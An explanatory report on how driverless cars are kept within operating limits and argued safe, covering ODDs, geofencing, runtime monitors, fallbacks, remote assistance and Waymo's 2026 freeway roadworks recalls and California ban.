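# How self-driving cars are kept within limits and shown to be safe, and whether the method works for software agents

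## What a driverless car does and what has to be shown about it

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all of the driving, and nobody on board has to watch the road. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). The best-known operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute (IIHS) is a research body funded by American car insurers.

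Makers of driverless cars restrict where and when the cars drive, record what they do, and run the same traffic situations many times. From this they argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Nobody has proved that the software is free of mistakes, and regulators do not ask for such a proof. The strength of the makers' argument depends a great deal on what driving consists of.

### The driving task

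Driving software works in a loop that repeats many times a second. Driverless cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and, in many cases, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the sensor signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van and a child at the kerb, and predicts where each could be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of those positions, and a controller converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. If the child steps off the kerb, the next pass through the loop starts from the child's new position and the plan changes. Some developers train one large neural network to do several of these steps together, which makes the steps less distinct within the software but doesn't change the work it has to do.

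*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the standards bodies ISO and SAE, provides the standard vocabulary and calls the work of driving the "dynamic driving task". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, quotes the full definition, which covers steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. The definition leaves out choosing the destination and the timing of the trip, which a passenger or dispatcher decides. The automated driving system (ADS) has to reach the destination without hitting anything, but it doesn't have to judge whether the trip is worth making.

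The same taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, under all conditions). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. At Level 4, under stated conditions only, the system does all the driving without human supervision and also handles the fallback, which is whatever has to happen when it cannot carry on as planned. IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare and Level 5 cars as nonexistent.

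A level describes the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver and is being negligent. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so one car can offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park.

Much of the safety problem at Level 2 comes from drivers, whose attention fades because supervising is monotonous, and many of whom trust the system too much. Level 4 removes the supervising driver, who could make mistakes but could also correct the car's. Waymo's remote assistance staff can send a car information and directions, but the car continues to drive itself. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous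 Vehicles*. From here on, "driverless" means Level 4.

### Containment and assurance

Letting a driverless car onto the road involves both containment and assurance. Containment keeps the system within the conditions and powers for which there is evidence of safety, such as certain streets, certain weather and speeds under a cap. Assurance is that evidence and the reasoning that connects it to a claim. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) adopts a standard definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Both are needed, because a car that stays inside its district could still run people over there, and evidence gathered in sunny Phoenix is not much use once the car is in a snowstorm.

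In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins asks the maker to show that the car drives safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. A Level 4 car with no driver aboard has only the second option. If the evidence does not cover the conditions the maker first had in mind, Hawkins advises narrowing them until it does.

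The method has six parts. The operating limits, or operational design domain (ODD), are the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. The fallback takes over when the system cannot continue, and normally brings the car to a stop. Telemetry is the data that the car records about itself and its surroundings and sends to its operator. Repeated tests run the software through the same described traffic situation many times to measure how consistent the outcomes are. Crash statistics compare the cars' record over millions of miles with that of human drivers. The safety case is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

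Containment can also make up for limited assurance, at least for a while. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves new software. The company's safety board decides whether and how to release it. The board can exclude denser fog from the permitted conditions, send the release to the fleet in phases, or cap the number of miles that the fleet may drive. A cap on miles limits how often people on the road are exposed to an undetected fault while the first real-world data come in, although it doesn't improve the software.

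### Thirty metres

A car is unusually easy to contain. It has one body, in one place at a time, and acts on the world mostly through its steering, accelerator and brakes. Its speed is limited, and so is the energy it can bring to a crash. It can also stop within seconds, and a stopped car is tolerable on most city streets.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h, or about 34 mph) when a hazard comes into view. Half a second later the brakes take hold and slow the car at 5 m/s², which is firm braking but not an emergency stop on a dry road. The car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m during the delay. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, v²/2a, or 225 ÷ 10 = 22.5 m, so the car stops in 30 m. Braking takes 15 ÷ 5 = 3 seconds, which makes 3.5 seconds with the delay. If the car has a mass of 2,000 kg, its kinetic energy falls in that time from ½mv² =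 ½ × 2,000 × 225 = 225,000 joules to zero.

A planner can use this formula to keep the car slow enough to stop within the clear road ahead. If fog cuts the clear view to 20 m, the top speed is just under 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. Braking distance and energy both grow with the square of the speed, so at a motorway speed of 30 m/s the car needs 105 m to stop and carries 900 kJ. The road surface matters as much, and Hawkins gives water and ice as reasons for including it in the limits. If a slippery road cut the car's deceleration to 2 m/s², it would need about 64 m and 8 seconds to stop from 15 m/s.

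However, the rule works only if the hazard is detectable and the sensors detect it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The car covers 7.5 m before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at about 14 m/s. To stop in time, it would have had to be travelling at no more than 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) when the pedestrian appeared.

Stopping can also cause harm. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation urged developers to fix cars that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

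### Absence of unreasonable risk

The pedestrian behind the van shows why engineers do not promise zero crashes. A car could pass every parked van at 28 km/h, and on some streets it should, but a car that slowed down for every possible hazard would not be much use as transport. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that developers have to balance safety against mobility and cannot foresee every situation in an open world, so they can reduce the risk but never remove it.

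The usual standard is therefore the absence of unreasonable risk. In the industry definitions that Favarò and colleagues collected in 2023, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". United States law also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk" in its definition of motor vehicle safety.

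Using a collision with a pedestrian as their example, Nolte and colleagues divide the probability of harm into three factors: how often the car behaves hazardously, for instance by braking too late; how long it spends near pedestrians; and how likely it is that someone or something still averts the collision. Containment mostly reduces the time of exposure by keeping the car away from some places, and a speed cap also lowers the severity of a collision. How often the car brakes too late has to be measured through tests and road records.

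None of this defines how much risk is unreasonable. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 cars, and the EU's rules for Level 4 both define it as more risk than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". That standard is higher than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or tired. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which also require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

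The global rules still contain no numerical performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley noted of the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under an amendment proposed to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the rules, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, and no approach would be preferred. A 2025 paper by Waymo's engineers lists twelve criteria for releasing software but leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. So for now manufacturers have a large say in choosing the standard they are judged by, and the regulator's power lies in questioning that choice.

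Some of the wording sounds stricter than it is. The draft that Sidley read provides that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and also that the system shall aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. These provisions are consistent because a car can be in a crash that somebody else caused. Regulation No. 157 makes a similar distinction for three types of motorway event. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, the regulation uses two models to identify the preventable scenarios, and the system is expected to avoid an accident in those.

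The public may well take "safe" to mean free of any risk, as the Cambridge Dictionary defines it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure safety arguments, advises developers to state the remaining risk openly and not to encourage people to expect zero risk.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) raises a more troublesome objection, which concerns averages. He asks whether negligent driving or an uneven spread of the risk becomes acceptable if a fleet crashes less often than human drivers do overall. He points to two mishaps involving robotaxis from the company Cruise, a crash with a fire truck and the dragging of a pedestrian. Both happened at the edge of San Francisco's Tenderloin, an economically distressed district. Two events are far too few to show that the risk falls more heavily on poor districts, but the total can fall even while a few people carry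 more of the risk than before. Waymo's engineers accept part of this objection. Favarò and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that a company has to look at both totals and conduct in single events, and they report that a single event has in the past blocked or restricted a deployment.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of what is known about driverless cars comes from the operators, who own the cars, the records and the simulators. Waymo also writes a good share of the published literature. Its papers are the best available evidence of how a company uses the method, but they are weaker evidence that the method works.

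Regulators differ over who checks that a car meets the rules before it goes on sale. In the European Union, an authority tests and approves each type of vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). As of March 2026, none of those standards specifically covered automated driving, according to Sidley. But Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how these cars behave on the road. In the federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), NHTSA foresees tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

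Academic safety engineers, such as Hawkins at York and Nolte's group at Braunschweig, work on the definitions and on gaps in the safety argument. Researchers at IIHS, which insurers fund, check the operators' records using crash reports that companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. The reporting rule does not require companies to disclose how many miles their cars have driven. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not work out how often their cars crash.

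## Setting and enforcing the operating limits

Software can keep a driverless car within its limits only if someone has written those limits down precisely enough to check. The joint ISO and SAE taxonomy (SAE J3016) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include features of the traffic or the road that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the definition leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" unexplained, so different teams can read it differently.

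### Writing an ODD

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD), with three top-level classes. Scenery covers things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs and marked zones. It includes traffic lights, which change state but don't move. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the car itself. Each class divides into finer attributes, and whoever writes the ODD chooses how much detail to give.

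Under ISO 34503, a broad term in the ODD covers every narrower category under it, so a maker that permits rainfall permits rain of any intensity. If the car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the ODD has to state that limit. The ODD also includes everything inside a permitted zone unless the maker explicitly excludes it. If a company draws a zone around a stretch of motorway and doesn't exclude roadworks, it has declared the car fit to drive through them.

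Here is a short ODD for an imaginary city robotaxi, with invented limits. The last column, which isn't part of ISO's format, shows where the car would get each value it has to check.

| Condition | Limit | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Inside the service boundary; the port excluded | Position and map |
| Road type | Streets with limits up to 50 km/h; motorways and slip roads excluded | Position and map |
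| Roadworks | No lanes closed for active roadworks | Road authority notices, cameras, lidar |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm an hour: up to 50 km/h. From 2.5 to 7.5 mm: up to 30 km/h. Above that: no driving | Weather service, rain sensor |
| Visibility | At least 100 m | Cameras, lidar |
| Road surface | No ice, snow or flooding | Thermometer, wheel slip, cameras, lidar |
| Data connection | Working link to remote assistance | Modem |
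| Traffic | Pedestrians and cyclists permitted; junctions under police hand signals excluded | Cameras, lidar |

Shakeri turns such a list into logical statements. Each attribute, such as the road type or the speed, has a value at a given time *t* and position (*x*, *y*). Each line of the ODD becomes a statement that compares this value with a limit and is either true or false. In Shakeri's example, the car is within its ODD as long as three statements are true: the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h.

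Suppose a driverless car is doing 55 km/h on an otherwise empty motorway, and the driver of a broken-down van ahead climbs out onto the carriageway. The second statement becomes false, so the car has left its ODD, although its road and speed haven't changed. Shakeri also allows for more than one interpretation of an attribute at the same time and place. This matters greatly in practice because the car's software has only sensor and map data from which to judge whether a pedestrian is actually on the road.

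### The domain on paper and the domain in the training data

The ODD describes the conditions a car is designed to handle. ISO 34503 uses the term target operational domain for the real-world conditions in which an operator or a city expects cars to work. If a city wants robotaxis all year and the ODD excludes snow, the target domain is larger than the ODD and someone has to plan for snowy days. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car right now. According to ISO, no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, so the car needs a fallback for conditions outside its ODD.

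Software that learns from examples also has an unwritten domain, which is the conditions its training has in effect prepared it for. A developer might permit night driving past roadworks and train the perception network on thousands of pictures of cones. If nearly all of them show closely spaced cones in daylight, the network may do badly with widely spaced cones at night. The car would still be within its ODD, so a check of its surroundings against the ODD would find nothing wrong.

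Collecting more data helps, but the number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly. An ODD with ten attributes that can each take four values has 4¹⁰ combinations, or a little over a million. Training data will include many examples of some combinations and almost none of others. ISO requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD to find out how much of it they cover. This can reveal that nobody tested heavy rain at night, but only if the ODD includes rain and lighting as attributes. It probably doesn't include cone spacing, so the comparison would not show whether the tests covered that.

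The boundaries also differ between cars. Shakeri points out that an ODD is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. As a result, one robotaxi at a traffic light can be inside its ODD while another at the same light is outside its own.

### Enforcing the limits, from the map to the monitor

A regulator may set the outermost limit. Until 21 November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, limited Waymo's cars to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north of the state and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. When the DMV enlarged the permitted areas, Waymo did not announce when it would start using them. The area an operator sets for its cars can therefore be much smaller than the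 area the regulator permits.

In software, a boundary of this kind is a polygon, a closed chain of map coordinates. To check whether a car is inside, a standard method is to extend a straight line outwards from its position and count how often the line crosses the boundary. The car is inside if the count is odd. If the position estimate can be wrong by two metres, the developer can move the boundary two metres inwards. A geofence mostly takes effect during route planning, before the car gets near the edge, because the software won't plan a route across it.

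A polygon alone is too crude for a city. A motorway on a viaduct and the street beneath it have the same coordinates on a flat map, and the car may be allowed on only one of them. Route-planning software therefore also uses a network in which junctions are points and stretches of road are links between them. The simplest way to forbid a stretch is to delete its link or give it so large a penalty that the planner never selects it. If the shortest route is 4 km by motorway and the best alternative is 6 km by street, the planner returns the 6 km route once the motorway links are deleted, without having to identify which roads are motorways.

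Some limits last only a few hours. ISO's list of zones includes dynamic ones, such as mobile work zones and areas of traffic management. An operator can add these to the map as temporary exclusions when it learns of them. In California, emergency officials can now order an exclusion by sending a company an electronic geofencing request, under new state rules announced on 28 April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company's fleet then has two minutes to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, and the company can lose part or all of its permit for a violation. At 15 m/s a car covers 1.8 km in two minutes, enough to clear a few blocks around a fire if the road out is open.

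The weather needs to be checked both before the operator sends out a car and while the car is driving. In ISO's example, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. Either the car or a dispatcher has to notice the rain and lower the maximum speed. The sensors need to be checked too, because mud on a lidar unit can reduce what the car detects as much as fog does.

A company can also tighten weather limits when it does not yet have a repair. In a May 2026 recall, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so it tightened the weather restrictions and updated the maps as an interim measure. All affected cars had the change by 20 April, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement.

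While the car is driving, a runtime monitor compares current conditions with the ODD. In Shakeri's terms, it checks whether each statement is true and raises an alarm if any is false. A cautious design also treats "unknown" as false, so that a failed rain sensor isn't taken to mean dry weather. Boundaries can include a duration. For example, ISO mentions an ODD that allows heavy rain for up to two minutes, so that a brief shower doesn't end automated driving.

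ISO also calls for the monitor to forecast an approaching limit early enough for the car to act. The time needed depends on the road. The city car in the previous section could stop within 3.5 seconds, but a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 2 km before the next exit, needs about 67 seconds to get off the road. If its monitor detects heavy rain only when it hits the windscreen, the car can no longer leave in time and has to slow down or stop on the motorway.

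When a driverless car is about to leave its ODD, ISO allows it to stop or to continue in a degraded mode, for instance at a lower speed, perhaps just long enough to leave the area.

### Coordinates and cones

The first two lines of the sample ODD, on area and road type, are much easier to enforce than the line on roadworks. To check a limit on place, the car needs its position and a stored map, but it doesn't have to understand what is going on around it. It can find its position from satellites, wheel rotation and lidar measurements matched to the map. Engineers can test the check in advance by running every stretch of road in the network through it. Outsiders can prove a breach with one photograph of an empty robotaxi on a forbidden motorway.

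"No active roadworks" is another kind of limit. The software has to detect cones, barriers, signs and workers, and then work out which lane they close. The ODD excludes roadworks because the car may perceive them badly, yet the car relies on that same perception to know when the exclusion applies. If the perception software misses a row of cones and also feeds the runtime monitor, the monitor detects no roadworks and the car drives into them at full speed.

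Suppose the perception software misses one closure in 100. If a second detector also misses one in 100, but for unrelated reasons, the two would both miss only one in 10,000. A monitor that relies on the perception software's output would leave the figure at one in 100. Real pairs of detectors would fall somewhere in between, because darkness and heavy rain degrade most detectors at the same time.

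An operator can sometimes handle a condition by excluding the place where it will occur. If the road authority announces that it will close a lane between two exits from ten at night, the operator can remove that stretch from the network for the night, so the cars don't have to detect the closure themselves. This works for planned closures if the notices are accurate and reach the operator, but not for a crash, a fallen tree or a crew that puts out its cones an hour early.

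Another option is to slow the car whenever the software gives even a modest probability of roadworks. That reduces the harm from recognizing them late, but it doesn't help when the software misses a closure entirely. Braking on a fast road for roadworks that aren't there is also hazardous.

A place limit can fail when the map is out of date or the position estimate is wrong. It is also blunt, since a ban on motorways meant to avoid the few miles with traffic cones rules out many miles that the car would have driven without trouble.

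### A few miles outside

How much does it matter if a car occasionally strays outside its limits? The total risk is a weighted average:

total risk = share of miles inside × risk inside + share of miles outside × risk outside

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has one crash per 10 million miles inside its ODD and one per 10,000 miles outside it, and that 0.1% of its miles fall outside. Over 10 million miles, the fleet drives 9.99 million miles inside the ODD, with 0.999 expected crashes, and 10,000 miles outside it, with one expected crash. Driving 0.1% of its miles outside the ODD therefore roughly doubles the fleet's expected crashes, from one to two per 10 million miles.

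Making the car twice as safe inside its ODD, which could take years, would reduce the total from about 2 crashes to 1.5. Halving the share of miles driven outside the ODD would have the same effect, and cutting that share to 0.01% would bring the total down to 1.1.

The formula also shows why changing the limits does little if the cars drive as before. Suppose a company removes roadworks from its ODD without changing the software. The cars drive the same miles and have the same crashes, but some of those miles now count in the second term instead of the first. The company's figures for risk inside the ODD will look better, while the public is no safer. Narrowing the limits until the evidence covers them, as Hawkins advises, lowers the risk only if the car observes the narrower limits.

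Both numbers in the second term are hard to measure. The operator estimates the share of miles outside the limits largely from the monitor, which can't count exits it doesn't detect. If the true share is 0.1% and the monitor detects only a tenth of those miles, the operator will record 0.01% and, with the same crash rates, estimate 1.1 crashes per 10 million miles instead of the true 2. The undetected miles are probably also more dangerous, because a car that detects the problem can at least slow down. A careful operator has little data on the crash risk outside the limits because it tries to keep its cars inside them.

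### Freeway roadworks in 2026

In 2025 Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The next year its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which includes Waymo's own chronology, is the best record of the first half of these events.

Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones once in Phoenix on 11 April and five more times on 19 April. The construction zones were planned in advance, so information about them could in principle have been added to the map before the cars arrived. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

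Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The company filed it with NHTSA on 17 June, before the remedy was complete.

The recall covered the 3,871 Waymo vehicles that had the fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a driver. The dated events add up to 13, but Waymo also mentions "other events" without counting them, so 13 is a minimum. Waymo owns the whole fleet and could send out new software, so nobody had to take a car to a garage. It began sending the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

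Waymo said the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the weighting was at fault, better perception would not be enough, because the planner seems to have weighed the closure against something else on the road. It would have to treat the closed lane as forbidden, or nearly so. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them more appropriately and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch pre-planned closures earlier and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

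Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes Waymo's later recall filing. These incidents presumably include the three cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows all lanes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a widely circulated video in which the car briefly drove onto the shoulder and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

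Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from vehicles repeatedly entering zones with workers and equipment (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

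The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also suspended freeway service in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, puts the total number of Waymo's operating areas at 13, while Potter puts it at 15. Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

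On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the news came out the next day. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, apparently the entire driverless fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. Most of the confusion over numbers in the press comes from the differences between these recalls and the June recall, which covered fewer cars and only one generation. The 13 events in the June recall are separate from the 11 in the November filing.

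Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents and described them as largely isolated, while the DMV called them recurring. Both descriptions could be accurate. Waymo's cars may have passed a great many freeway closures correctly, and without that number nobody outside the company can calculate how often they fail. The DMV was also concerned that the problem had returned after a fix. Waymo had found a fault, updated the software across its fleet and gone back onto the freeways, but a few months later its cars were again driving into closed lanes, where workers rely on cones to keep traffic out.

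The recall report treats the entries as a defect in the driving system and does not make clear whether Waymo's ODD formally excluded freeway roadworks. Either way, staying out of a closed lane was a limit on conditions, and the cars had to perceive the closure to obey it. The seven entries on a single day in May also show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. The cars run the same software, so a cone layout that misleads one car can mislead the next. A car that recognises a closure could warn the others, but no warning is sent if every car misses it.

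The remedy in November was to limit where the cars drive. Rivers reports that, for now, they avoid closed freeway lanes by staying off freeways altogether. Waymo had also resorted to freeway restrictions in April and May. An operator can impose such a limit without knowing what is wrong with the perception software, and a regulator can verify it without access to the code. Lifting the limit is harder. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date. This requires evidence of how the system handles driving conditions, which a map of permitted roads cannot provide.

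The ban makes trips slower and may also add risk on city streets. Passengers who would have taken the freeway may now use these streets, which have no freeway work crews but many more pedestrians and junctions. Without crash rates for both kinds of road, we can't tell how much this added risk offsets the risk avoided on freeways.

Limiting where the cars drive also could not have fixed the problem behind the other recall, their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Police can direct traffic at any junction in a city, so a boundary could keep the cars away from them only by keeping the cars off the road. Rivers reports that software had already solved one of the two problems before Waymo filed the recalls. It must have been this one, since it had no equivalent of the freeway ban.

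## Stopping safely when the limits are reached

If a driverless car reaches the edge of its ODD or breaks down, its fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition. The ISO and SAE taxonomy, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition mentions no harm other than crashes, so a car that breaks down across the doors of a fire station meets it as long as nobody drives into the car, even though it may block fire engines.

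### From the fault to the tow truck

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a fallback, from flash ice and a failed power supply to violent passengers. The car first has to detect the problem. The runtime monitor compares the surroundings with the ODD, and self-checks look for dead sensors or a falling voltage. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons with up to eight experts, using yes-or-no questions and tracing what would follow from each answer. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. These were brainstorming sessions, so they don't show how often each outcome would occur.

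When the car detects a problem, its mildest response is to keep driving with reduced function. For example, if a failed sensor shortens the distance at which the car detects objects, it may still be able to drive slowly on easier roads. Otherwise it can pull over onto a hard shoulder or into a gap at the kerb, or stop in its lane.

The best place to stop depends on the road and what has gone wrong. On a motorway, traffic comes up behind a stopped car at 30 m/s, so the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous in a city, where traffic is slower and drivers expect stopped vehicles. A car that has met heavy rain can still steer to the kerb, but one with failing steering might swerve into the next lane on the way, so it may be safer to stop in its own lane.

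A car can carry out the stop it has chosen only if the necessary parts still work. Suppose it needs ten seconds to find a gap, change lanes and stop at the kerb. For those ten seconds it needs steering, brakes, some of its sensors, a computer, and electricity for all of them. In an ordinary car the driver is part of the backup, because a strong push on the pedal still slows the car when the brake assistance fails. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so it needs a second way to brake and steer. It also needs a second power supply, because if one cable supplied everything and broke, the car would have to stop but would lack the power to carry out the stop.

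Two identical backups can share a defect. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear plants, where engineers use emergency diesel generators of different designs for that reason. A car that has lost only its backup power still drives normally, but it has no protection against the next fault. Current rules don't specify whether it may finish the trip.

The last step is recovery. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or a human operator, on board or remote, confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance in the rules on how to get the car off the road if the cause remains. Someone then has to decide whether to leave the car where it is or let it drive, impaired, to a better place, and both can be dangerous.

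### Help from a distance

That person usually works in an office, sometimes on another continent. In remote assistance, the car sends a request with its camera images, and a human replies with information or advice. The request might be about whether a traffic light is really out of order, or which side of a row of cones is open. The assistant can confirm the car's reading of the scene, choose between proposed paths or mark points for the car to follow, but the automated driving system still steers and brakes. In remote driving, a human steers and brakes in real time, often with a wheel and pedals.

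Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote driving handles roadworks and accidents better than remote assistance, because a remote driver can take over while the car is moving, whereas an assisted car has to stop first. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. But they concede that assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay.

Delay matters far more when a car is moving. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 3.75 m in 250 milliseconds. If a human were driving it remotely, the picture would have to travel one way and the command the other, so the car would cover 7.5 m, not counting the human's thinking time. For a car waiting at a junction, half a second hardly matters unless the scene changes.

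*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the differences in delay between companies as a serious risk. But its 300-millisecond danger threshold comes from research on remote driving, and at most of the companies remote staff only give advice. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

The Senate office's point about the advice itself is stronger. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, although all seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. A car can reject bad advice only if its software detects the danger, but cars request help when their software is uncertain. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

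When the connection fails, several companies' cars are designed to stop, typically at the roadside. A remotely driven car without a driving system of its own cannot do that, so developers often have it simply brake. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this braking from about 186,000 starting situations, each with a human driver following the car that lost its connection. The situations were based on recorded traffic on a straight city street. Any substantial immediate braking led to high collision rates. The simulated drivers could brake but not swerve, and the researchers do not present the rates as estimates of how often real crashes would happen.

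A small calculation shows why the rates were high. Two cars travel at 15 m/s, 15 m apart, and the first brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes just as hard and still hits the first car at about 11 m/s. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² and the car behind brakes at 6 m/s², the gap never falls below 8 m. But with this gentler braking, the first car travels 37.5 m before it stops, instead of 14 m, with nobody steering.

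A car with its own driving system should do better because it can look for a safe place to stop, but Brettin, Salem and colleagues found that it may have to do so in conditions its driving system wasn't designed for. For example, if the ODD excludes roadworks, the car may call a human to guide it through some. If the connection drops halfway, the car has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre in the roadworks. They propose allowing remote help only where the car can still reach an adequate stop without the connection, if necessary with a separate system built for that purpose. This would rule out remote help in many of the difficult places where operators most want it.

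### What makes a stop safe

A stop is safe if the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on where the car stands, who is near or under it, whom it blocks and how long it stays. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work on how often a fleet makes such stops, how risky each position is and how quickly someone resolves each stop. Roughly, the added crash risk is the number of stops times the minutes per stop times the risk per minute. Clearing cars in half the time therefore reduces the added risk as much as halving the number of stops.

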